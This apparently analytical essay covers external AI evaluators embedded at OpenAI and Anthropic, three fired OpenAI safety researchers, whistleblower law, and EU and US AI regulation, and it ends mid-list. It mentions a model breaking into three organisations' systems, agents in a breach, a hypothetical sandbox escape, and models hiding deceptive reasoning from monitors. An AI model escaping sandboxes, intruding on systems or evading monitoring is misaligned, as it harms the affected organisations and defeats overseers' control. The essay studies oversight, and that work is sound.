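OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a different task. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will assess four claims, which thezvi reproduces: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will have access to selected models, including unreleased ones, and to the relevant training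 data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. If all six work full time, Apollo will spend about 24 person-months at OpenAI, compared with six person-weeks for the summer's monitoring review.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. It can sample versions of the model saved during the run, records of what the model did, and the monitors' output. METR chooses its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another review of monitoring but have not agreed on its scope.

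Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models. OpenAI and Transluce have so far only stated an intention to carry out a follow-on assessment, which would take about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results influence decisions to release a model, and would examine operators' decisions more directly than any other part of the programme.

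Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work is closer to consulting than to supervision, though it may well make the models safer.

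The table compares the five agreements. A dash means that press coverage of the agreement does not give the term.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 6 | — | — | — |
| Duration | — | 4 months | — | 6 weeks, with about 8 more intended | — |
| Systems open | Tools similar to those of risk staff; no customer data, privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Saved models and records from one training run | Selected models, alignment tests and safety case documents | Internal models and systems, for monitoring training |
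| Internal messages | — | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack |
| Staff interviews | Staff may talk as to a colleague, except on excluded subjects | Approved staff; others on request | — | Approved researchers | — |
| Who sets the questions | METR can assess risks, incidents and practices | Agreed in advance as four claims | METR, within the agreed run | Agreed in advance | Agreed in advance, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |
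| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR may dispute publicly | Confidential information; Apollo may explain the effect | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports | After redaction | Nothing on internal-only models | Selected findings and lessons |
| Payment | — | — | — | — | — |
| Conflict rules | Financial and operational independence; team kept separate from other METR staff | — | — | — | — |

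Nobody has settled who will pay evaluators, which is a serious gap. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". METR is better placed than most, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But METR also says that AI companies have given it access and tokens for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose this kind of support if it loses a lab's goodwill.

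### Attestation

Under an unusual rule in its agreement, Apollo can publish information based on conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI confirms the information in a formal attestation or Apollo can establish the finding independently.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could check the monitoring records for a gap and, if it found one, report it on that evidence. If the records were missing or Apollo couldn't access them, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI confirmed the account, Apollo could publish it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but could not publish the account.

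This rule is defensible. Staff misremember things, speak loosely and repeat claims they haven't checked, as Ilya Sutskever did in his memo about Altman, and an outsider may misunderstand them. An attestation also puts the company on record, so it can't later dismiss the statement as one employee's opinion.

The rule works badly when an employee describes something OpenAI would prefer to deny. OpenAI then decides whether Apollo can publish a statement about OpenAI, and Apollo can publish without that approval only if it has evidence that OpenAI has agreed to provide. Asking OpenAI to attest to the statement might also reveal who made it, especially if only a few people knew about the monitor. Apollo's right to report a refusal gives some protection, because a series of refusals would look bad, but readers would not know whether OpenAI had refused to confirm something trivial or alarming.

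In METR's 2025 review of Anthropic, the company first made its statements in writing, and METR then sought private interviews with employees who had not seen them. This sequence was better than the one at OpenAI, where the company checks what staff have said, because staff could expose a mistake in the company's account.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. When OpenAI announced its programme two months later, many safety researchers thought it fell well short of "employee-like access".

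Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow access. She said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack. Apollo's assessors must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on Apollo's approved list. Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An assessor who can talk only to approved employees may never speak to the one who noticed a message board in May.

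Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which is a reason to discount the article's tone, but the restrictions it lists come largely from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

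OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and will share what it learns. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and they can use a process to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. In its announcement, OpenAI described the assessments as supporting its commitments under a voluntary White House accord, and thezvi notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

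The programme does not meet the ordinary meaning of the pledge. Restricted access to some systems would not by itself break the pledge, since employees at any large company face such restrictions. But employees can ordinarily read colleagues' messages and put questions to people they don't know on other teams without first telling management. METR's staff at Anthropic come much closer to having that freedom.

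These assessments may still be useful. Apollo will publish a report on the internal use of unreleased models, the stage that supervisory bodies find hardest to see. Nathan Calvin, another critic of the terms, called the agreements reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as a first step towards broader ones, and thezvi agrees. None of the four assessors has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi also points out. This omission is more basic, and Slack access would not fix it.

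### Trade secrets and security

The labs' main objection to wider access is that evaluators could leak what they see. OpenAI and Anthropic compete on training methods worth billions of dollars, and METR works with both of them as well as Google, Meta and Amazon. Even an honest evaluator could cause harm, because it's hard to forget a successful technique seen at one lab when advising another. Some leaked details could also help people misuse a model.

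Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and someone had later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but small nonprofits can't spend as much on security as the companies they assess.

In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also said that researchers who run experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools.

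Secrecy is a weak objection to most of these proposals. A private interview need not lead to the publication of any trade secret, and a statement that an evaluator could not see certain training data reveals almost nothing about the data. Publication can be timely and still leave a few weeks for redactions. Access to code is riskier because a leak could do real damage, but precautions such as company-owned devices and supervised visits can reduce the risk without limiting what an evaluator may ask. At Anthropic, METR's embedded team works under enforceable agreements that forbid it from sharing Anthropic's information with other METR staff, including those who collaborate with the company on other projects.

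A person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters that information a lab considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, in its 2025 checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that its model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible token and the next, since a model that did so could reason about deception without writing anything down. The answer depends partly on the model's architecture, which METR's embedded team is not allowed to see. The team would presumably have to trust Anthropic's answer or look for indirect signs in the model's behaviour.

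A good redaction process can handle cases like this better than a ban. Anthropic's 2025 report redacted details of how the company trained its models and filtered their data. METR had read the original and could tell the public that the redactions were justified on balance. It also persuaded Anthropic to add a description of the evidence behind one of them. The public still had to trust METR, which had no commercial reason to hide the details.

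### Access levels and assurance levels

Words such as "deep" and "employee-like" are hard to compare between companies. Two papers from January 2026 proposed more exact scales. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Jacob Charnock and colleagues separate what evaluators can do with a model, what they learn about it, and how long they have. They then define three access levels:

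- AL1 combines "black-box" access, in which evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, with minimal information.
- AL2 combines "grey-box" access, which opens up part of the model's workings, with substantial information.
- AL3 combines "white-box" access, which opens the model's internals fully, with comprehensive information.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels that grade how much confidence an audit can justify. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information than at AAL-1, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. The paper presents AAL-1 as a baseline for the industry and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

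Both papers predate the embedded agreements, so their levels apply only approximately. The Frontier Risk Report was around AL2, because METR could read the models' raw reasoning and received much private information. It looked at whole companies, as an AAL-2 audit would, but relied heavily on what the companies chose to provide. METR's present arrangement at Anthropic is the best candidate for AAL-2. It gives METR nearly all the information that AL3 calls for, but falls short of that level because it excludes model architecture.

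Apollo, Transluce and METR at OpenAI are probably at AL2 for the systems within their scope, and their short or narrow assignments fit AAL-1. Goodfire is hard to place because interpretability work requires access to a model's internals, which may give it the closest view of OpenAI's models, but it isn't checking the company's claims on the public's behalf. A high access level therefore doesn't guarantee a high assurance level. None of the five arrangements approaches AAL-4, because they all depend on the company's continued cooperation.

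### No power to stop a decision

None of the published terms lets an evaluator delay a training run, a test or a release. In the hypothetical sandbox escape, a METR researcher at Anthropic might hear about it from a colleague on Wednesday morning and ask how the team knows the sandbox has no second hole. The trustees could not act that quickly. But if the team restarted the test anyway, the researcher could only try to persuade someone more senior, or publish an account later.

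An assessor at OpenAI would be less likely to hear in time. Apollo's team can't read the Slack channel where engineers might discuss the repair, and an engineer who wanted to raise doubts about it might not be on the approved list. METR's assignment at OpenAI covers one training run, so an escape during an unrelated test could fall outside it.

Evaluators also have no formal power to challenge a lab's decisions. When METR found in May 2026 that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate, the model was already on the market. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, but the finding did not require the company to restrict the model while better evidence was lacking.

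If evaluators had a stop power of their own, labs would become even more selective about whom they invited, and an evaluator that had approved a release might be reluctant to report faults in it later. It makes more sense to send urgent findings to a body that already has the authority to act on them, such as OpenAI's SSC. In October CNBC listed the evaluators' reporting structure among the unresolved questions. No known term requires Apollo to tell the committee about an urgent finding, or OpenAI to wait for Apollo's reports before it releases the next model.

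## The dismissed OpenAI researchers and what staff may tell outsiders

Evaluators inside a lab often need an employee to tell them where to look, and the employee needs to know what they can safely say. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, so talking to outsiders was part of his job.

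### The leak investigation

All three worked on subjects a supervisor would want to hear about. Korbak and Balesni studied monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, was also seeking an agreement between companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up.

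On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and the company began looking for the source of the leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal article, reports that security staff then asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, had drafted a proposal on readable reasoning similar to Balesni's. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

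### What each side says

OpenAI's research leaders wrote on 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they also said that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company told NPR each researcher had broken its policies more than once and that the problem was wider than their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled or who received it.

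The researchers give three different accounts of what OpenAI told them:

- Korbak says he heard only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing.
- Balesni says OpenAI objected that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He says the company had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed its secrets from his proposal before sharing it.
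- Wang says OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She had received the access for recruiting and had asked for its removal. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, so it is unclear what the company did object to. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI or being The Information's source, and Greenblatt also denies leaking to reporters.

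The disappearing messages are not evidence of a leak, though an employer can reasonably be troubled by them. Because the messages were deleted, OpenAI could not check what had left the company, and the researchers could not prove that nothing secret had. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice.

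The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were clear. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI was still developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. Both accounts could be partly right, since OpenAI may have had a clear general rule on confidentiality without having worked out how it applied to an employee whose task was to build trust with investigators.

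Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. Balesni has since considered a less sinister explanation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing it were "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia", made worse by lack of sleep. There isn't enough public evidence to tell whether the dismissals resulted from a real breach, a mistaken investigation or a pretext. OpenAI has a fair reason not to debate employment matters in public, but it could have given the three its reasons in writing, which they say it never did.

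*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter of 29 October in which twenty House Democrats asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. There is no public sign that the warning reached the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Employees who get such a reply from their managers need to know whom else they may tell.

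### The letter to the oversight bodies

The three researchers published their letter on 8 October. They addressed it to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, all of which they described as responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI. They made three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside evaluators with employee-like access, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to retreat from it.
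2. It should preserve the monitorability of its models.
3. It should keep dialogue open between its safety researchers and outside organisations, and state clearly how staff may work with them.

In a staff memo, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. OpenAI has since acted on them only in part. It signed agreements with four evaluators less than six weeks after the letter, but on narrower terms than Altman had promised. In its public reply, OpenAI supported an industry-wide commitment on monitorability that would include itself. The researchers had wanted a firmer commitment from labs not to go ahead with developments that make models harder to monitor while safety still depends on monitoring them. The reply also contained no rules for staff who talk to outsiders. None of the three bodies appears to have answered in its own name.

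Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company, but the fear is easy to understand, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining itself, and proposes the quality of its new rules for staff as an early test of its intentions.

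### What California law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, so they are little help to someone reporting a danger that isn't yet illegal. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, not because a law required it to.

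California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, partly fills this gap. The table draws on the law's text, as published by FindLaw, and on LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, which also covers the state's older general law.

| | Reporting a catastrophic danger | Reporting a broken law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee |
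| What they must have reasonable cause to believe | The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public | The developer has broken a law, including SB 53 itself |
| Whom they may tell | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in the first group with authority to investigate or correct the problem | A government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem |

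LawAI thinks the first group probably includes most staff who work on AI safety, though a court may have to decide. Contractors have no protection under either column. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts of the bill covered them, along with board members.

A danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The team that saw an agent using a message board in May 2026 would have had trouble showing that what it saw met this definition.

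Large developers must also run an internal channel through which the first group can report anonymously. The reporter gets monthly updates, and officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for anyone a report accuses. The SSC's chair should see them too, because he is entitled to the information that directors regularly receive. But a quarterly summary is too slow for a decision about restarting a test. The law also does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

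The rules of proof favour an employee who sues. The employee has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. State fines for retaliation cannot exceed $10,000 per violation, so a lawsuit is a much stronger deterrent.

### Does the law cover a conversation with METR?

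SB 53 does not cover an informal exchange with a contracted evaluator. METR is not a government authority, an employee's superior or a colleague, so the law did not protect Korbak's messages to METR and Greenblatt, however serious their content. The law does not protect evaluators either. If METR took an employee's warning to the attorney general and OpenAI cancelled its contract in response, METR could not sue for retaliation under SB 53.

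The researchers' internal complaints may be treated differently. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access, and Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. Those conversations might qualify if the listeners had the right authority and the researchers reasonably believed they were reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. A general argument for better monitoring might not be specific enough.

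The law might not cover even a report to the SSC. The committee can order safety measures, but it belongs to the nonprofit and doesn't manage the company's staff, so a court might not treat its members as having authority over an employee. The legislature could remove this uncertainty by adding oversight committees and contracted evaluators to the list of people whom staff may tell.

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors, shareholders and people working for a company's suppliers, who could include an evaluator's staff. LawAI notes that it also covers family members, which would matter in the Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. The directive can also protect people who go public, for example when the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Act applies these protections to reports of breaches of the Act. However, the directive covers breaches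 of EU law, not every serious danger, and an employee in San Francisco could not count on it. It lets a company appoint an outside organisation to run its reporting channel, but a casual message to an evaluator without that role would not be a report through the channel.

Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, a lower threshold than SB 53's 50 casualties. It is meant mainly to let staff report safely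 to the federal government, so it may not cover a conversation with METR.

### Four ways to let staff speak

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling these conversations. METR, which also works with OpenAI's competitors, has since hired Greenblatt. Nothing suggests that METR or Greenblatt has misused OpenAI's secrets, but no company can let every employee decide privately which secrets are safe to share. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for keeping some information from the public, and presents access for evaluators as the substitute for public disclosure.

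Labs and evaluators have proposed or adopted several arrangements that balance this interest against the supervisor's need to know.

| Design | Nearest example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential interviews | METR's October proposal to developers | Staff can describe a manager's mistake without the manager present | The lab can't check what staff disclosed |
| Direct line to the supervisory body | Transluce's right to raise concerns with the SSC | The concern reaches people who can halt a release | Part-time directors may not read it in time |
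| Written rules on sharing | Anthropic's rules for talking to METR | Staff know the limits before they speak | The rules may exclude the evidence that matters |
| Management in the room | OpenAI's rules for Apollo | The lab can correct errors and protect secrets | Staff are unlikely to criticise their superiors |

OpenAI requires Apollo to include the company in conversations with unapproved staff. This rule can also protect the employee, because OpenAI can't later claim it didn't know about the conversation. But the rule helps least when the concern is about management. An employee whose warning an executive had already dismissed would gain little by repeating it to an evaluator in front of that executive. Wang worries that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

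Written rules would have helped most in this case. An Anthropic employee who is unsure what they may tell METR can check the list of excluded categories, whereas OpenAI's list names approved people without specifying what staff may say. But Anthropic's exclusions include model architecture, which was the subject of Balesni's concern. Under Anthropic's rules, he would have known the limit but still couldn't have told METR the technical details of the risk.

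Employees could report those details directly to the supervisory body. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce, which is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, can take disagreements over access or redactions to the SSC. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. OpenAI could give its own employees a similar route for anything too secret to tell an evaluator. That would give the committee another reason to have full-time staff, who could read an urgent message the same day.

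Confidential interviews raise the same problem as the Signal chats, because the lab can't tell what its employees have said. If employees used an approved channel, the evaluator could keep a record that the lab can't normally read. If the lab suspected a leak, it could ask the SSC to examine the relevant messages and decide whether an employee had broken the written rules. OpenAI would have to trust the committee with evidence about its own staff, but it has already agreed to let the committee see Transluce's unredacted findings.

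## Public regulators: the EU AI Act, American state laws and the White House accord

Public regulators can act without a lab's invitation. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand AI companies' documents, test their models and fine them. California can require reports of serious incidents, and New York will be able to from January 2027. The US federal government relies mostly on promises that six companies made at the White House in September 2026.

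### The AI Office's powers

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, the versatile models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Makers of the most capable ones have extra duties under Article 55, including testing them, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. These duties began in 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or punish breaches until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, handles most of the enforcement.

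Legislators amended the Act just before enforcement began. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but did not postpone enforcement against the makers of general-purpose models. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office new investigatory powers and authority over AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

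The European Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under its current text of *Article 91*, it may request the documents the Act requires a company to write, plus anything else it needs to judge whether the company is complying. The request must set a deadline and state the possible fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. A company's lawyers may write the reply, but the company remains responsible for it. Toronto's police board also had a right to information, but it could not fine a chief who answered badly.

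*Article 92* also lets the AI Office evaluate a model, either to judge compliance when the company's documents are not enough or to investigate a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale danger from the most capable models. The Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission may then request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to test it.

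*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted on 20 July, sets out the details of this access. It can include the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), the computers that run it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging, so that the company can't see which tests the evaluators ran. On paper this goes further than METR's access at Anthropic, which excludes model architecture, and a company can't end it by cancelling a contract. But the regulation is about access to models, and doesn't mention interviewing staff or reading their messages. The Commission would have to rely mainly on document requests for evidence about an operator's decision.

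The Commission chooses the experts, and a company can only submit objections. To judge the experts' independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with AI companies in the previous 12 months. This sensibly guards against capture, but it counts against METR and Apollo Research, which work with the labs the Commission is most likely to investigate. Few other groups have their experience. The AI Office's own evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine models itself (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

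Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses can face a fine. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

The July regulation lets the Commission act faster. When there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on preliminary evidence of a breach and before it opens formal proceedings. The process might take only days, though the regulation sets no timetable. A company could challenge such an order in court, because Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures and the regulation's main purpose is to settle procedure.

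These powers suit releases much better than tests. A request to reduce a risk could perhaps cover how a company runs its sandboxes, but only after an evaluation had raised a serious concern. No article expressly lets the Commission halt a training run or stop a team from restarting a test.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company must have intentionally or negligently broken the Act, misled the Commission, refused access to a model or ignored a measure the Commission requested. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It normally has five years from the offence to impose a fine, though new steps in the investigation can restart that period, up to a total of ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Operators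 may be more careful if they expect a fine, but it comes too late to correct the decision that led to it.

### The first use of the European powers

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in their dealings with the AI Office. In one set of requests, the Office asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

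The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's break-ins, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In Anthropic's case, its model had entered the systems of three organisations without authorisation. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. California's attorney general reached a similar view of OpenAI's voluntary disclosures that autumn.

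Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that it applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which supports the view that the attack falls outside the Act. But some of the agents ran on a commercial model, and Article 55 requires companies to address risks from a model's development as well as its sale. Under the narrower reading, a company could avoid supervision by keeping its most dangerous models in-house. That is a good reason to prefer the broader reading, but a court would still have to reconcile that reading with the Act's wording.

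Public reports describe requests for information but no evaluations, ordered measures or fines. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also has a political reason to hesitate. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The examiners who supervised Silicon Valley Bank also had ample powers and were slow to use them, though they faced much less pressure.

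### The Code of Practice

A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among those that signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, and a company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies.

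The Code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, asks companies to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. A company may skip this if the model is similarly safe to one that has already met the Code's standards, or if it looked early for suitable evaluators and could not find any. The second exception could matter a great deal because there are so few suitable evaluators. After release, companies also have to give some independent evaluators free access to the model so they can study it.

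The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If an incident meets the definition of a serious incident, this schedule could keep a regulator informed throughout a long investigation.

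### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects some whistleblowers and requires developers of frontier models (the largest and most capable ones) to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

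Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. SB 53 can therefore make a company's promises legally binding. If a lab's framework required someone outside the team to inspect a sandbox before any restart, operators who skipped the inspection would expose the company to a penalty. But this gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since violations of those are hard to prove.

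The larger developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Few other legal duties deal directly with models the public may never see. The companies write the summaries themselves, and SB 53 gives the state no right to check them against the underlying records.

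New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden companies to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed this ban.

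The department also supervises banks, so its staff have experience examining companies from the inside, but the RAISE Act doesn't give them the right to examine AI labs this way. Neither state's frontier law provides for routine inspections or lets officials stop a training run, test or release. State officials still have their general powers, which California's attorney general used to subpoena OpenAI and then to ask a court for changes in its practices.

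A federal law could pre-empt, or displace, both state laws. The Trump administration has tried to restrict state AI laws without waiting for Congress. It told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones for a Justice Department task force, but the administration missed the deadline for this review, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, although the task force could challenge one in court. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors a bill that her office said would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Congress has not enacted that bill, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is still due to take effect in January.

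### The White House accord

The federal government has mostly asked for cooperation. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, as Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. In June 2026 an executive order asked companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Hatheway argued a month before the order that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight. A bad test result might persuade a company to delay a release, but the company would make that decision.

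On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack other systems.
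2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
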